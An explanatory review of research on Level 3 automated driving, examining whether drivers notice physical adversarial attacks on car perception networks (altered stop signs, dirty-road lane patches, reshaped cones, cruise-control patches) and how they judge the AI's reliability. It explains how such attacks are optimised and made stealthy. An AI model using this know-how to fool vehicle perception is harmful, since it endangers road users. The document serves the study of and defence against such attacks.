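# How drivers judge the reliability of AI perception under physical attack in Level 3 automated driving

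## Level 3 driving, machine perception and physical attacks

Cars with automated driving features rely heavily on cameras, and neural networks identify what is on the road from the camera images. A physical adversarial attack deliberately alters a real object or surface, usually a stop sign in published examples, so that such a network misreads it. In *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs*, Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed people images of stop signs to which an algorithm had added visible markings. A person can still read the sign at once, but a classifier, a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of categories, gets it wrong. Garcia and colleagues report 0% classifier accuracy on such images, a figure they took from the earlier work that supplied the algorithm. It applies to the classifiers in that work and is weak evidence about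 any particular car.

A misread stop sign need not matter much if the driver is watching the road and can brake. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car does all the driving within set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when prompted. The driver therefore has to decide how far to rely on the car's perception, usually without knowing how it works.

### Who has to watch the road

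SAE International, an association of engineers, defines the levels in J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Its scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). The April 2021 edition is still current. Its ISO/SAE counterpart, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), was on sale in September 2026 as "Current, Under Review", and ISO/SAE began work on a successor in August 2023.

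J3016 splits driving into three parts and specifies who does each. The first is steering and speed control. The second is detecting objects and events and responding to them. The third is the fallback, the response when the system fails or is about to leave its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for).

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
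| Steering and speed | System | System | System |
| Detecting and responding to objects and events | Driver | System | System |
| Fallback | Driver | Person in the driver's seat | System |
| Person's role while the system is on | Driver, who must supervise | "Fallback-ready user" | Passenger |

A Level 2 driver must check what the feature does, correct its mistakes and do the rest of the driving. Someone who reads messages in a Level 2 car is failing to supervise it. At Level 3, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry association, the driver "has no obligation to monitor the driving environment" or to supervise the feature. PAVE (2026) tells people in a public handout that in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car they are not driving while the feature is on, but must drive when it requests this. At Level 4 the system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself, so nobody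 has to be ready to take over.

Under J3016, a Level 3 driver must be "receptive". The driver must respond to a takeover request, the car's signal to resume driving (a "request to intervene" in J3016 and a "transition demand" in UN rules). SAE International distinguishes receptivity from monitoring with the example of a fire alarm, which a person can become aware of without having monitored it. Receptivity also covers failures that are evident without a request. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls to the left, the driver should feel it and act. The driver need not notice that the glass has dropped out of a side mirror, because the loss is not apparent and does not impair the automated driving.

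A misread stop sign differs from both examples. It can be as dangerous as the burst tyre, but the driver feels no jolt. J3016 makes the system responsible for monitoring its own performance and issuing a takeover request when it detects a failure or the edge of its design domain. This works for a broken radar sensor, but an adversarial change can make the network produce a confident wrong label while every component is in working order. Unless something else in the car, such as a map or a second sensor, contradicts the label, the system detects no fault and issues no request. A silent failure is an error of this kind, which the system does not detect and so does not announce.

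J3016 assigns roles according to how a system is designed, regardless of how people use it, so a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. The taxonomy defines what a Level 3 driver is supposed to do, but not what drivers believe or how they behave. Many drivers may not know the difference between the levels. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, cite a finding that, before the first Level 3 car reached the European market, 92% of European consumers thought they could already buy a self-driving car. Kim and colleagues also expect hands-free Level 2 systems to make Levels 2 and 3 harder to tell apart, because the two can look alike from the driver's seat.

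Researchers also confuse the driver's duties at Levels 2 and 3. Garcia and colleagues state the Level 3 duty correctly, but then make the general claim that drivers need to monitor driving automation. Zhang, Chen and Xiong designed the survey in *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks* around Level 3. Yet before showing a video of an attack, they told participants that they needed to supervise the vehicle, which is a Level 2 instruction. This probably made participants more alert than a Level 3 driver would be, which may have affected their answers.

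### How a network reads an image

A camera image reaches the computer as a long list of numbers that give the brightness of each colour at each pixel. The network passes these numbers through many layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps to produce a score for each category, such as stop, yield or speed limit. The category with the highest score becomes the label. Engineers train the network on labelled images instead of specifying what a stop sign looks like. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that gets smaller as the correct category scores better.

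On the road, the software also has to find a sign in the scene before it can label it. An attack on a stop sign can therefore make the software mislabel the sign or miss it altogether.

In lane keeping, a network outputs the shape of the lane lines rather than a label, and an attack succeeds by bending that shape. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual process. The software crops the camera frame to the road surface, the network marks points along the lane lines, and a fitting step turns the points into curves. A controller then plans a path, typically midway between the curves, and computes the steering angle that follows it.

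### Why a chosen change works and random noise does not

An adversarial change is the answer to an optimisation problem. In the notation of Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, a survey of the field, with small simplifications, the problem is

$$\max_{x'} \; L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon$$

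- $x$ is the original image, as a list of pixel values, and $x'$ is the altered one.
- $y$ is the correct label.
- $f_\theta$ is the network, and $\theta$ stands for its weights.
- $L$ is the loss, which grows as the network's output moves away from $y$.
- $\|x'-x\|_p$ measures the size of the change. With $p=\infty$ it is the largest change to any single pixel value; with $p=2$ it is ordinary straight-line distance.
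- $\epsilon$ is the budget, the largest change allowed.

The attacker searches all images within $\epsilon$ of the original for the one on which the network does worst. Training changes the network's weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of images, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

Noise of the same size usually does nothing, and the reason is mostly arithmetic. For small changes the loss behaves roughly like a straight line. Yan and Yin use this linear approximation to derive the basic attacks, and the contrast with random noise follows from it as well. If $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel value $i$, and $g_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to that value, then

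$$\text{change in loss} \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

An image of 100 by 100 pixels in three colours has 30,000 values. Suppose an attacker can change each value by up to 2 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to see, and raising any value by one step changes the loss by 0.0001, up for some values and down for others. An attacker who knows the slopes can move every value in the direction that raises the loss, for a total increase of 6. With random noise of the same size, about half the changes raise the loss and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The net change grows only with the square root of the number of values, and is typically about 0.035.

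Under the most common loss (minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label), a rise of 6 divides that probability by about 400, while a rise of 0.035 reduces it by about 3%. These numbers are invented, and in a real network the slopes are unequal and change as the image changes, but the gap between the two rises still widens with the number of pixels. This gap also explains why a driver's experience of bad images is a poor guide to how the car's software will perform under attack. Grain, drizzle and dirty lenses alter the image in ways that nobody chose to mislead the software.

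### What a physical attack adds

The calculation above assumes that the attacker can set each pixel value directly. With a roadside sign, the attacker can change only the surface, and the resulting image varies with distance, viewing angle, light and camera. Printers also do not reproduce colours exactly. A physical attack therefore has to keep the loss high across a range of views, while a digital attack needs to do so for only one image. A faint pattern would mostly be lost in printing and across these views, so physical changes tend to be large enough to see. Attackers therefore aim for stealthiness rather than invisibility, and stealthiness depends on how ordinary the altered object looks to people.

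An attack on steering also has to work on successive camera frames. In the cars that Sato and colleagues modelled, the steering angle can change by at most 0.25° per 10-millisecond control step. Even if one frame produces an absurd steering command, the wheels turn by no more than 1.25° before the next frame arrives, and at 45 mph the car drifts sideways by a harmless 0.3 millimetres at most. The attack must also keep working as each small swerve changes the camera's view. Published success rates on real vehicles vary.

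### The three stimuli in the human studies

The research on drivers uses three kinds of altered image, and they differ in what a person could notice.

The perturbed stop signs in these studies have visible markings, and a person can tell one from a clean sign when the two are side by side. Zhang and colleagues took their sign from ShapeShifter, one of a family of attacks that make detectors miss the sign, while Garcia and colleagues used an algorithm designed to cause misclassification. A difference in ratings between the two studies could come partly from how the signs looked.

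The dirty-road patch is a patch on the road surface with a grey pattern that looks like dirt or stains. It looks like a repair to people, who can still see the real lane lines clearly, but it makes the lane-detection network detect bent lines, which the car then follows. Sato and colleagues developed it against a Level 2 system. They aimed to push the car out of its lane in less than 2.5 seconds, which they give as the average reaction time of an attentive driver, and a Level 3 driver who is reading is unlikely to react faster.

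Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is a standard way of solving the maximisation problem above. It takes many small steps, recomputing the slopes after each one and pulling the result back within the budget whenever it strays outside. The resulting pixel noise is so faint that the altered sign in the study by Garcia and colleagues looked almost identical to the original. Yan and Yin class PGD as a digital attack, not a physical one, because it alters the image data and leaves the sign itself untouched. In a study of drivers, it serves as a limiting case because the viewer has no visible cue that the image was altered, so any doubt about the AI's reading has to come from what the viewer already believes about AI.

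### Describing what the driver knows and believes

Situation awareness has three parts: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Zhang and colleagues apply them to the stop sign. The driver would have to notice that something has altered the sign, understand that the AI may therefore fail to detect it, and foresee that the car may drive through the junction without stopping. The second step requires more than it does in ordinary driving, where understanding a stop sign means knowing that one has to stop, and an altered sign hardly interferes with that. The driver also has to understand how the AI will process the altered sign, which the road scene does not show.

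Trust calibration is how well a person's trust in a system matches what the system can do. A well-calibrated driver lets the car handle a motorway traffic jam that it was designed for, but keeps a hand near the wheel where roadworks have made the lane markings confusing. Trust can be too high or too low. A driver who never switches on a system that works well loses the benefit of it.

Overestimation, a narrower term, means that a person rates the AI's chance of reading an object correctly (its perceived reliability) above the AI's measured performance on that object. If a driver thinks the car will probably recognise an altered stop sign, but the car's classifier gets that sign wrong on every trial, the driver overestimates the AI. Showing overestimation requires both the person's rating and a measurement of the AI's performance, and that performance should be measured on the system the person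 was asked to judge. Garcia and colleagues asked about "the current AI technology" and deliberately left the phrase unexplained, so each participant may have had a different system in mind.

Overtrust is reliance on a system beyond what it can do, and it shows in behaviour. At Level 2, an example is a driver who stops watching the road because the car seems to manage. At Level 3, drivers are allowed to look away, so looking away is not in itself evidence of overtrust. A Level 3 driver would show overtrust by glancing up, seeing a stop sign ahead and that the car is not slowing, and doing nothing because they assume the car has detected the sign. Overestimating a system's ability may lead to overtrust, but a survey rating cannot establish that it did. Garcia and colleagues infer overtrust from such ratings when they conclude that people "tend to overtrust AI in driving automation systems".

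## Four views of the driver's role when the AI is fooled

Researchers, engineers and people in the car industry disagree about what a Level 3 driver can contribute when an altered object fools the car's perception. Some regard an informed driver as a useful safeguard. Others think drivers misjudge the AI too badly to step in. A third group thinks a handover takes too long whatever the driver believes, and a fourth doubts that the attacks work well enough on production cars to matter much. Several authors hold more than one of these views.

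### An informed driver as a safeguard

An adversarial change misleads the network but usually leaves the object recognizable to people. *Drivers' Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems* (Garcia, Mishler and colleagues, 2022) argues from this difference that a prompt takeover can help keep the car safe, provided that drivers know the AI's weaknesses and can predict when it might fail. The paper compares the driver to a phone user who notices that voice recognition has misheard a command, corrects it and then adjusts how they use the feature.

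The argument needs four premises:

1. People can still read the altered object correctly.
2. The driver is looking at the road at the time, or a warning makes the driver look.
3. The driver knows that such changes can defeat the car's cameras, and so suspects a misreading early enough.
4. The driver then takes over quickly and safely.

Premise 3 matters because a driver who waits to feel that the car is not slowing for a stop sign may brake too late. The driver needs no theory of neural networks to respond to that feeling, but has little time to do so. Suppose a car at 45 mph normally brakes for a sign at a gentle 3 m/s², and the driver can brake hard at 7 m/s². The gentle stop has to begin about 67 metres before the line, and the hard one about 29 metres before it. The driver therefore has about 1.9 seconds between the first evidence of a problem and the last moment for a hard stop, less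 than the 2.5 seconds that Sato and colleagues allow an attentive driver to react. A driver who already suspects that the car may misread the sign can react sooner.

The comparison with a phone is weak for a similar reason. A phone user notices a misheard command at once and is only briefly annoyed, but a misread sign may have no visible effect until the car should be braking. A Level 3 driver may also be looking elsewhere, which makes premise 2 the hardest to satisfy.

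Supporters of this view therefore hope that training and warnings will help drivers. Wang, Parker and colleagues describe the role of human drivers in vehicle cyberattacks as understudied compared with technical defences, and they examine training and warning systems. Petkac also argues, in the driving-simulator experiment *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks*, that training can help drivers recognise and respond to attacks on automated vehicles.

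### Drivers who misjudge the AI

People's ability to read an altered sign easily can also be a disadvantage, because a driver who reads it without effort may assume that the car does too. Garcia and colleagues (2025) used this reasoning to predict that people would overestimate the AI more when a change was nearly invisible than when it was obvious. Their results did not support this prediction, but they still concluded that people overestimate the AI.

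There are other reasons to expect overestimation. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier automation research holding that people usually assume machines work flawlessly and trust them in advance. In 2022 Garcia and colleagues suggested that some people have a "perfect automation schema", a habit of expecting very high performance from automated systems.

This argument also has four premises:

1. The AI in the driver's car would really misread the object.
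2. The driver expects the AI to read it correctly.
3. If the driver notices something odd, an everyday explanation comes to mind before an attack does.
4. A driver with these beliefs does not step in, or steps in too late.

Premise 3 is plausible because drivers are used to seeing altered signs. The 2022 paper gives the example of a sticker that makes a stop sign read "Stop Eating Animals". A driver who has passed many such signs without incident has little reason to treat another set of marks as a threat.

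Premise 4 links drivers' beliefs to their behaviour. Garcia and colleagues cautiously suggest that drivers who overtrust the AI may be unprepared to take control, and that drivers who do not understand it may let it carry on after an error. But a driver who strongly trusts the car may still brake when it approaches a junction too fast, and a sceptical driver who is reading a message may do nothing.

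### The handover as the weak point

Some executives and experts say that passing control back and forth between car and driver in Level 3 is unworkable or unsafe, according to a Reuters report that TimesLIVE carried in February 2026. Much of the criticism concerns money. John Krafcik, a former chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, says that carmakers and customers who have tried Level 3 find it is not worth the effort. Paul Thomas, who runs the North American business of the supplier Bosch, doubts that it will ever make financial sense. But Doug Field of Ford defends Level 3 as an affordable way to save drivers time.

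Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, questions Level 3 on safety grounds. The system has to detect that it needs a person, warn that person and keep driving until they take over. He estimates that this takes "minimum 6 seconds, probably much more". At 60 mph, a car covers about 160 metres in six seconds. He thinks it makes more sense to offer Level 4 under a range of conditions wide enough to be useful.

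None of these critics discusses adversarial attacks in the report, but the argument extends to them easily. In that form the premises are:

1. An attack often causes a silent failure, so no takeover request comes.
2. Even after a request, a driver who has been looking away needs several seconds, and the attack may leave fewer.
3. A safeguard inside the vehicle can act in the time available.
4. The attack does not fool the safeguard as well.

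Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, support premises 3 and 4, although they simulated a Level 2 system. They describe the driver's reaction time as a critical delay and recommend automatic emergency braking that uses data from an independent sensor. They note, however, that emergency braking in some cars may rely on the same network predictions that the attack has corrupted, and that some cars disable it while driver assistance is on.

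Emergency braking would also do little about a missed stop sign, because it reacts to an impending collision and there is none when a car runs the sign at an empty junction. A map of stop sign locations would be more useful in that case.

Walker Smith's preference for Level 4 has a drawback in this setting too. If an attack keeps a Level 4 car from detecting a problem, nobody on board has the job of reading the sign correctly.

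### Production cars as harder targets

All the arguments so far assume that the attack works. Sceptics answer that laboratory success rates say little about cars on the road, for three reasons:

1. Most published rates come from research models or from networks that the attacker could study in full.
2. An attack developed on one model often fails on a commercial system that the attacker cannot inspect.
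3. Commercial systems do not depend on a single image, so a brief misreading may do no harm.

The third reason mainly concerns memory. Some commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it. To hide a stop sign from such a system, an attack has to succeed during almost the whole approach, because one correct reading is enough to defeat it. In an invented example, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each of 20 independent readings hides it in all 20 only about 12% of the time. Real readings are not independent, because consecutive camera frames resemble each other, and this improves the attacker's odds. Memory can also help an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that is not there, since the system may store a single false reading.

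The setting also supports the sceptics' case. Published attacks usually target stop signs, but a Level 3 system that operates only on highways will meet few of them. Lane lines and speed limits matter more there.

Other researchers dispute the first two reasons. In 2022 Garcia and colleagues cited research in which attacks carried over to unknown models, because networks trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between categories. Chen and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to know the target system fully, since anyone can rent or buy a car of the same model and reverse-engineer it. But they grant that only some adversarial patches make the network err and then cause unsafe driving. Their simulation inserts the errors directly into the network's output, so it can test what a safeguard does after a successful attack but not how often attacks succeed.

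The size of the danger also depends on how many people attempt an attack, so a low success rate alone would not determine it. Because an altered sign stays in place, one that fools only one car model in fifty may still fool every car of that model that passes.

### Where the views are compatible

The 2022 paper by Garcia and colleagues makes the compatible claims that an informed driver could help and that today's drivers are poorly informed. It proposes explaining to users the AI's limits and the outside factors, such as hackers, that can impair it. Zhang and colleagues likewise want cars to communicate the AI's vulnerabilities as well as its capabilities. Aiping Xiong, a co-author of that survey, has since worked on *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, a simulator study by Li, Gao and colleagues of whether explanations help Level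 3 drivers under attack. These researchers evidently think better information might correct drivers' misjudgement, so the informed-driver argument depends on their remedy working.

Defenses inside the vehicle can also help the driver. *WIP: From Detection to Explanation*, by Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, proposes a system in which a large language model compares structured vehicle data with the official US manual on road signs and signals. The system is meant to distinguish ordinary sensor errors from deliberate manipulation and explain the difference in readable terms. If it worked fast enough in a moving car, it could warn the driver of some failures that would otherwise be silent.

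Chen and colleagues emphasize automatic braking but still call human intervention vital for complex or prolonged faults. The two safeguards can conflict, however, because emergency braking takes priority in their simulation and can override a driver who is trying to steer back into the lane.

A sceptic about the danger can accept much of this as well. Sign memory is a protection inside the vehicle, whether or not its designers had attackers in mind, so a sceptic who thinks it works can consistently ask for more protections of that kind. The sceptics' view is harder to reconcile with the view that drivers overestimate the AI, because if production cars read most altered signs correctly, a driver who expects them to do so is roughly right.

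### The points in dispute

The disagreement comes down to six questions.

1. **Do people notice the change?** An informed driver can anticipate a misreading only after seeing that something is wrong with the object. Spotting marks on a picture in a survey is easier than spotting them from a moving car. Zhang and colleagues suspect that drivers who are able to detect an attack would probably miss it in actual driving, or decide that the marks do not matter.

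2. **What do they believe about the AI?** This matters a great deal to anyone who wants to rely on the driver. It matters much less to critics of the handover, because a driver with perfectly accurate beliefs still needs time to look up and take control.

3. **Is the belief wrong for real cars?** In 2022 Garcia and colleagues deliberately chose images at the two extremes of classifier performance, 100% and 0% correct, to get the clearest contrast. Against a car that read half of the altered signs correctly, the same high expectation would be a smaller error.

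4. **How does experience colour the belief?** Years of ordinary driving supply ordinary explanations, such as ice for a dark patch on the road, and hardly any driver has knowingly met an adversarial attack. Advocates of training have to show that a short lesson can compete with that experience.

5. **Is there time to act?** The answer depends on when the clock starts. Walker Smith's six seconds assume that the car has detected a problem and issued a warning. In a silent failure the driver's time runs instead from whenever they happen to notice the altered object or the car's wrong response to it.

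6. **Does information help?** The kind of information may matter. Garcia and colleagues expected people who understood AI better to trust it more, so a general lesson about AI could raise trust that is already too high, while a warning about a specific weakness should lower it. Explanations from the car can also be wrong. In *What did my car say?* (2025), a simulated driving study, faulty explanations lowered passengers' ratings of the car's driving ability even though the driving was identical. Under attack, an explanation that draws on the fooled network will repeat the network's mistake. A dashboard that lists the signs the car has detected would simply leave out the altered one, and the driver would have to notice that it was missing.

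## Whether people notice altered signs, objects and road surfaces

An informed driver can help only after noticing something, and "noticing" can mean four things. A driver who sees a stop sign with black and white rectangles stuck on it may still be able to read it as a stop sign, may think it looks unusual, may suspect tampering, or may take over driving because of it.

Drivers can notice something unusual, or even take over, without suspecting an attack. A faded sign looks unusual, but hardly anyone suspects tampering. A driver may take over before a dark patch on the road because it could be a pothole. Reading a sign correctly is weak evidence that a driver noticed an alteration, because the attacks usually leave signs readable.

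Researchers make confident, contradictory claims about whether people notice these attacks, often without saying which meaning of "notice" they intend. Yan and Yin write that human observers easily identify patch attacks. Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, say that drivers can often detect stickers or odd lighting on a sign, which limits such attacks when a driver can intervene. They offer no data from drivers. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) presents a patch that follows the edge of a traffic sign, on the reasoning that drivers in a hurry look at the pattern in the middle. That is plausible, but testing it would require measuring where people look while they drive.

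Most of the actual measurements come from short user studies inside papers that present a new attack.

### A dirty patch on the road

Sato and colleagues recruited 100 drivers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to imagine driving with automated lane centring in control. Each participant saw still frames from the driver's viewpoint, taken 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 seconds before the patch would have pushed the car out of its lane. For each frame, they said whether they would take over to avoid danger or a potential safety risk. The patch carried its adversarial pattern at one of three strengths, and a control patch had the same base colour but no pattern. The researchers described the study as a survey about road surfaces and did not mention attacks.

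Even with the most visible pattern, fewer than 25% of participants chose to take over in the last frame, when the patch was about 7 metres away. At 3 and 2.5 seconds, when an average driver would still have had time to react, fewer than 20% did. For the two fainter patterns, fewer than 15% took over at those moments, about the same as for the plain patch. So the few who did take over were probably reacting to a patch on the road, whatever its pattern.

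Sato and colleagues call this a test of stealthiness, but they also describe the most visible pattern as dense and prominent. Most participants presumably saw it and did not consider it a reason to take over. The researchers suggest that the public does not know a dirty road patch can be a hazard. If so, the low takeover rate reflects drivers' beliefs about the car more than their ability to see the patch.

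They stretch the result further by applying it to pedestrians, who might report a suspicious patch. From the takeover rate of under 25%, they infer that more than 75% of people at that distance would not find the patch suspicious enough to affect driving. But a person can think a patch looks suspicious and still leave the steering to the car.

The sample also leaves out wary drivers, because Sato and colleagues accepted only people who chose not to take over on the same road without a patch. This screening removed participants who clicked at random, and it suits an attack aimed at people who like using lane centring. However, the takeover rates therefore describe people who were already comfortable with the system, 79% of whom had used such a system.

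### A misshapen traffic cone

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) changed the shape of a traffic cone so that a car's camera and its lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, would both miss it. The attack moves points on the surface of the metre-tall cone by an average of just over 3 centimetres. The altered cone is meant to look like a worn or slightly broken one.

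The user study compared four red cones: a normal one, the adversarial one and two with ordinary damage. Each cone appeared in two street photographs, digitally inserted once near and once far away. The 105 drivers, again recruited on Mechanical Turk, answered whether the red object in each picture was a valid traffic cone. The normal and adversarial cones each got about 60% yes answers. The damaged cones got fewer, although the car's software detected both.

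This question measures whether participants accept the object as a proper cone, not whether they detect an attack. A participant may notice a dent and still answer yes, because battered cones are common and still work. Another may answer no for a reason unrelated to the attack. About 40% rejected even the normal cone, and Cao and colleagues suspect this was because its colour and shading did not match the photograph. They did not ask participants whether someone had tampered with the cone or whether a car would detect it.

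A driver may also only need to recognise a cone, not notice that it has been altered. A cone in the middle of the lane is an obstacle either way, and a driver who sees the car heading for it has reason to brake.

Cao and colleagues also asked which of the four cones had the most anomalous shape, with "No Anomaly" as an option. One of the damaged cones and "No Anomaly" got the most votes, and the adversarial cone got the fewest. This question comes closer to testing whether the object looks unusual, but each participant could name only one cone, so someone who found two odd would name the odder one. Still, if the adversarial cone had looked odder than the normal one, it should have received more votes than the normal one, and it did not.

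### Telling altered objects from ordinary ones

A yes rate on its own says little, because some people call almost everything odd and others almost nothing. Signal detection theory separates this tendency from the ability to tell two kinds of object apart. It uses two rates:

- The hit rate $H$ is the share of altered objects that people flag.
- The false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of unaltered objects that they flag.

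The measure of ability is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, $z(0.5)=0$, $z(0.84)\approx 1$ and $z(0.16)\approx -1$.

In the usual model, every object gives the viewer some impression of oddness, which varies from one look to the next. This impression is on average $d'$ standard deviations stronger for altered objects than for unaltered ones. The viewer flags an object as altered when the impression passes a personal threshold. A viewer who is quick to suspect alteration has a low threshold, which raises both hits and false alarms but leaves $d'$ unchanged.

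For the cones, count "not valid" as a flag. About 40% flagged the adversarial cone and about 40% flagged the normal one, so

$$d' = z(0.40) - z(0.40) = -0.25 - (-0.25) = 0$$

People could not tell the two cones apart on this question. Without the normal cone for comparison, a reader might have concluded that 40% of drivers noticed the attack. The $d'$ of zero is approximate because the published rates are rounded. With 105 people judging one picture of each cone, a true $d'$ of about 0.3 in either direction could also produce equal rates by chance.

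Generated sign images give a very different value. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, use an AI image generator to make artwork that a car mistakes for a traffic sign. Their method is called DiffSign, and its images resemble logos or street art, some with pandas in them. They asked 121 people, "Do you think there is a real [Sign Type] in this image?" For ordinary signs 90% said yes, and for DiffSign images 21% did. If "no" counts as a flag, the hit rate is 79% and the false-alarm rate 10%:

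$$d' = z(0.79) - z(0.10) = 0.81 - (-1.28) = 2.09$$

People distinguish this artwork from real signs very well, which is what the attacker wants, because the attack is supposed to make the car detect a sign where people see only a picture. For the cones, a high $d'$ would have meant that the disguise had failed. Neither $d'$ value is evidence that anyone suspected an attack. A driver can recognize a panda mural as a picture and still have no reason to expect the car to brake for it.

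An older attack in the same comparison kept the word "STOP" in its generated images, and 68% of participants took those images for real stop signs, giving a $d'$ of only 0.81. Ma and colleagues infer that people recognise a stop sign mainly by its text. This would help explain why a driver can easily read a badly marked sign as long as the word is still legible.

Ma and colleagues tested stealthiness by separately asking participants, "Do you think this image is likely to appear in daily life?" For DiffSign, 41% said yes, compared with 63% for the images with the word "STOP" and between 12% and 18% for three other attacks. The published results do not include a figure for ordinary signs on this question, so neither a false-alarm rate nor $d'$ can be calculated.

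### Patches that hide the distance to the car ahead

Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front, and an attack can make the software misjudge that distance. The main attack in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes the camera data inside the car. The driver cannot see that change through the windscreen, only on a monitor showing the camera's picture.

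The researchers seated 30 drivers behind the wheel of a parked car and played recorded highway scenes on its monitor. They asked whether participants noticed anything abnormal that would prompt them to take control to avoid risk or danger. This question combines two of the meanings of noticing, so someone who saw a strange patch but thought it harmless would have to answer no, as would someone who saw nothing.

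Patches of random noise stood out to more than 75% of participants. With the two faintest versions of the optimised patch, nobody chose to take over after watching the video, and fewer than 20% did after examining an enlarged still frame.

Zhou and colleagues also showed participants one image of a physical patch, made with an earlier method that requires a large patch on the back of a truck. Of the 30 participants, 24 (80%) said they would take over, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. The researchers conclude that physical patches cannot escape human detection, but one image is weak evidence for such a general claim.

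They also report no takeover rate for an ordinary truck shown in the same way. If 5% of participants would have taken over for an ordinary truck, $d'$ would be about 2.5. If half would have, because a series of questions about abnormal scenes had made them wary, $d'$ would be about 0.8. Sato and colleagues included a plain patch to measure this kind of baseline, and it accounted for most of the takeovers at the fainter levels.

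The 80% figure is compatible with the figure of under 25% for the dirty road. The 80% is for a large printed pattern on a truck, shown to people who were looking for abnormalities, whereas the dirty road had a stain and was shown to people who thought they were answering questions about road surfaces.

In the same study, Zhou and colleagues report that 99% of participants would look at the monitor while driving. That figure is impossible if 30 people each answered once, because the closest possible shares are 97% and 100%. It may be a slip, but it matters because the value of hiding a patch from the monitor depends on how often drivers look at the monitor.

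### Measures that replace people with formulas

Attack researchers also estimate stealthiness without asking people, by calculating how much an image has changed. Cao and colleagues use a score called LPIPS, which compares two images through the internal responses of a neural network. Their average score was 0.10, and they say people generally cannot tell two images apart at that level. Sato and colleagues report that even their most visible pattern averaged at most 10.9% brighter than the road surface.

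Such figures are useful for comparing versions of the same attack, and can show how much success an attacker gives up by making the change less visible. When Cao and colleagues lowered the limit on how far each point of the cone could move along any direction from 2 centimetres to 1 and then 0.5, the success rate in 100 recorded driving scenes fell from 100% to 93% and then 76%. But the size of a change is a poor guide to how people interpret it, because they may take a small dent for vandalism and see nothing unusual in a large stain.

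The result of a simulation can also depend on the assumption that drivers are more likely to notice larger changes. Zhou and colleagues simulated a driver who intervenes once the average change to the image passes a threshold. With emergency braking disabled, their attack succeeded in 82.6% of runs when the threshold was 2% or higher, 20.4% when it was 1%, and none when it was 0.5%. Nobody has established whether real drivers have such a threshold or, if they do, where it lies.

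Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* that researchers judge the naturalness of attacks case by case, which leads to errors, bias and inconsistencies. They collected human ratings of attacks in driving scenes, recorded where the raters looked, and trained a network to predict the ratings, partly by imitating the raters' gaze. A common scale would make it harder for researchers to choose a test that favors their own attack. But it would measure only how natural an object looks, and the dirty-road study suggests that many drivers would leave the car in control even when the object looks strange.

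One reason Li and colleagues give for caring about naturalness is that people can find an unnatural attack and remove it. This reason has little to do with drivers. Careful inspection of a still image is a fair test of whether a road worker or pedestrian would notice an attack, because they can stop and look for as long as they like, but it is a much less fair test of whether a driver would.

### From pictures to the road

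Still images probably exaggerate how much drivers would notice, because drivers cannot study a scene for a minute as participants can. With their faintest patches, Zhou and colleagues found higher takeover rates for stills than for video, although the stills were also enlarged and shown after the video. Sato and colleagues also expect lower rates in practice because they used a local road, and patches on a highway are visible only from much farther away, and because they added the patch digitally, which may have made it look less natural.

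Some differences between a survey and real driving could make drivers more likely to take over. A survey participant risks nothing by leaving the car in control, whereas a driver with family in the back may be more cautious. A picture also leaves out movement, including the car's first slight swerve, which might alert a driver who had ignored the patch. Seeing movement could have a large effect, but only on a driver who is watching the road.

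The rarity of attacks is a further problem. Participants in these studies saw altered objects in a large share of the pictures, while a driver may pass many thousands of signs without meeting an altered one. A person with a $d'$ of 2.09 can catch 79% of altered objects by accepting false alarms on 10% of ordinary ones, but on the road that would mean taking over at about one in ten signs. To limit false alarms to one per thousand signs, the same person would have to raise the threshold until the hit rate fell to about 16%. This figure assumes that the bell-curve model holds at such a high threshold, which is doubtful, but drivers who rarely meet attacks will still tend to ignore evidence of one.

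Researchers who present a physical attack have an incentive to find that people don't notice it, because that makes the attack more impressive. Zhou and colleagues have the opposite incentive with the physical patch, because its visibility is part of their case for changing the camera data instead. The studies are also not fully independent, since Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen co-authored three of the four (the road-patch, cone and DiffSign papers). This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the road-patch and cone studies have better controls than the cruise-control study, but it is a good reason to want a replication by researchers with no attack to promote.

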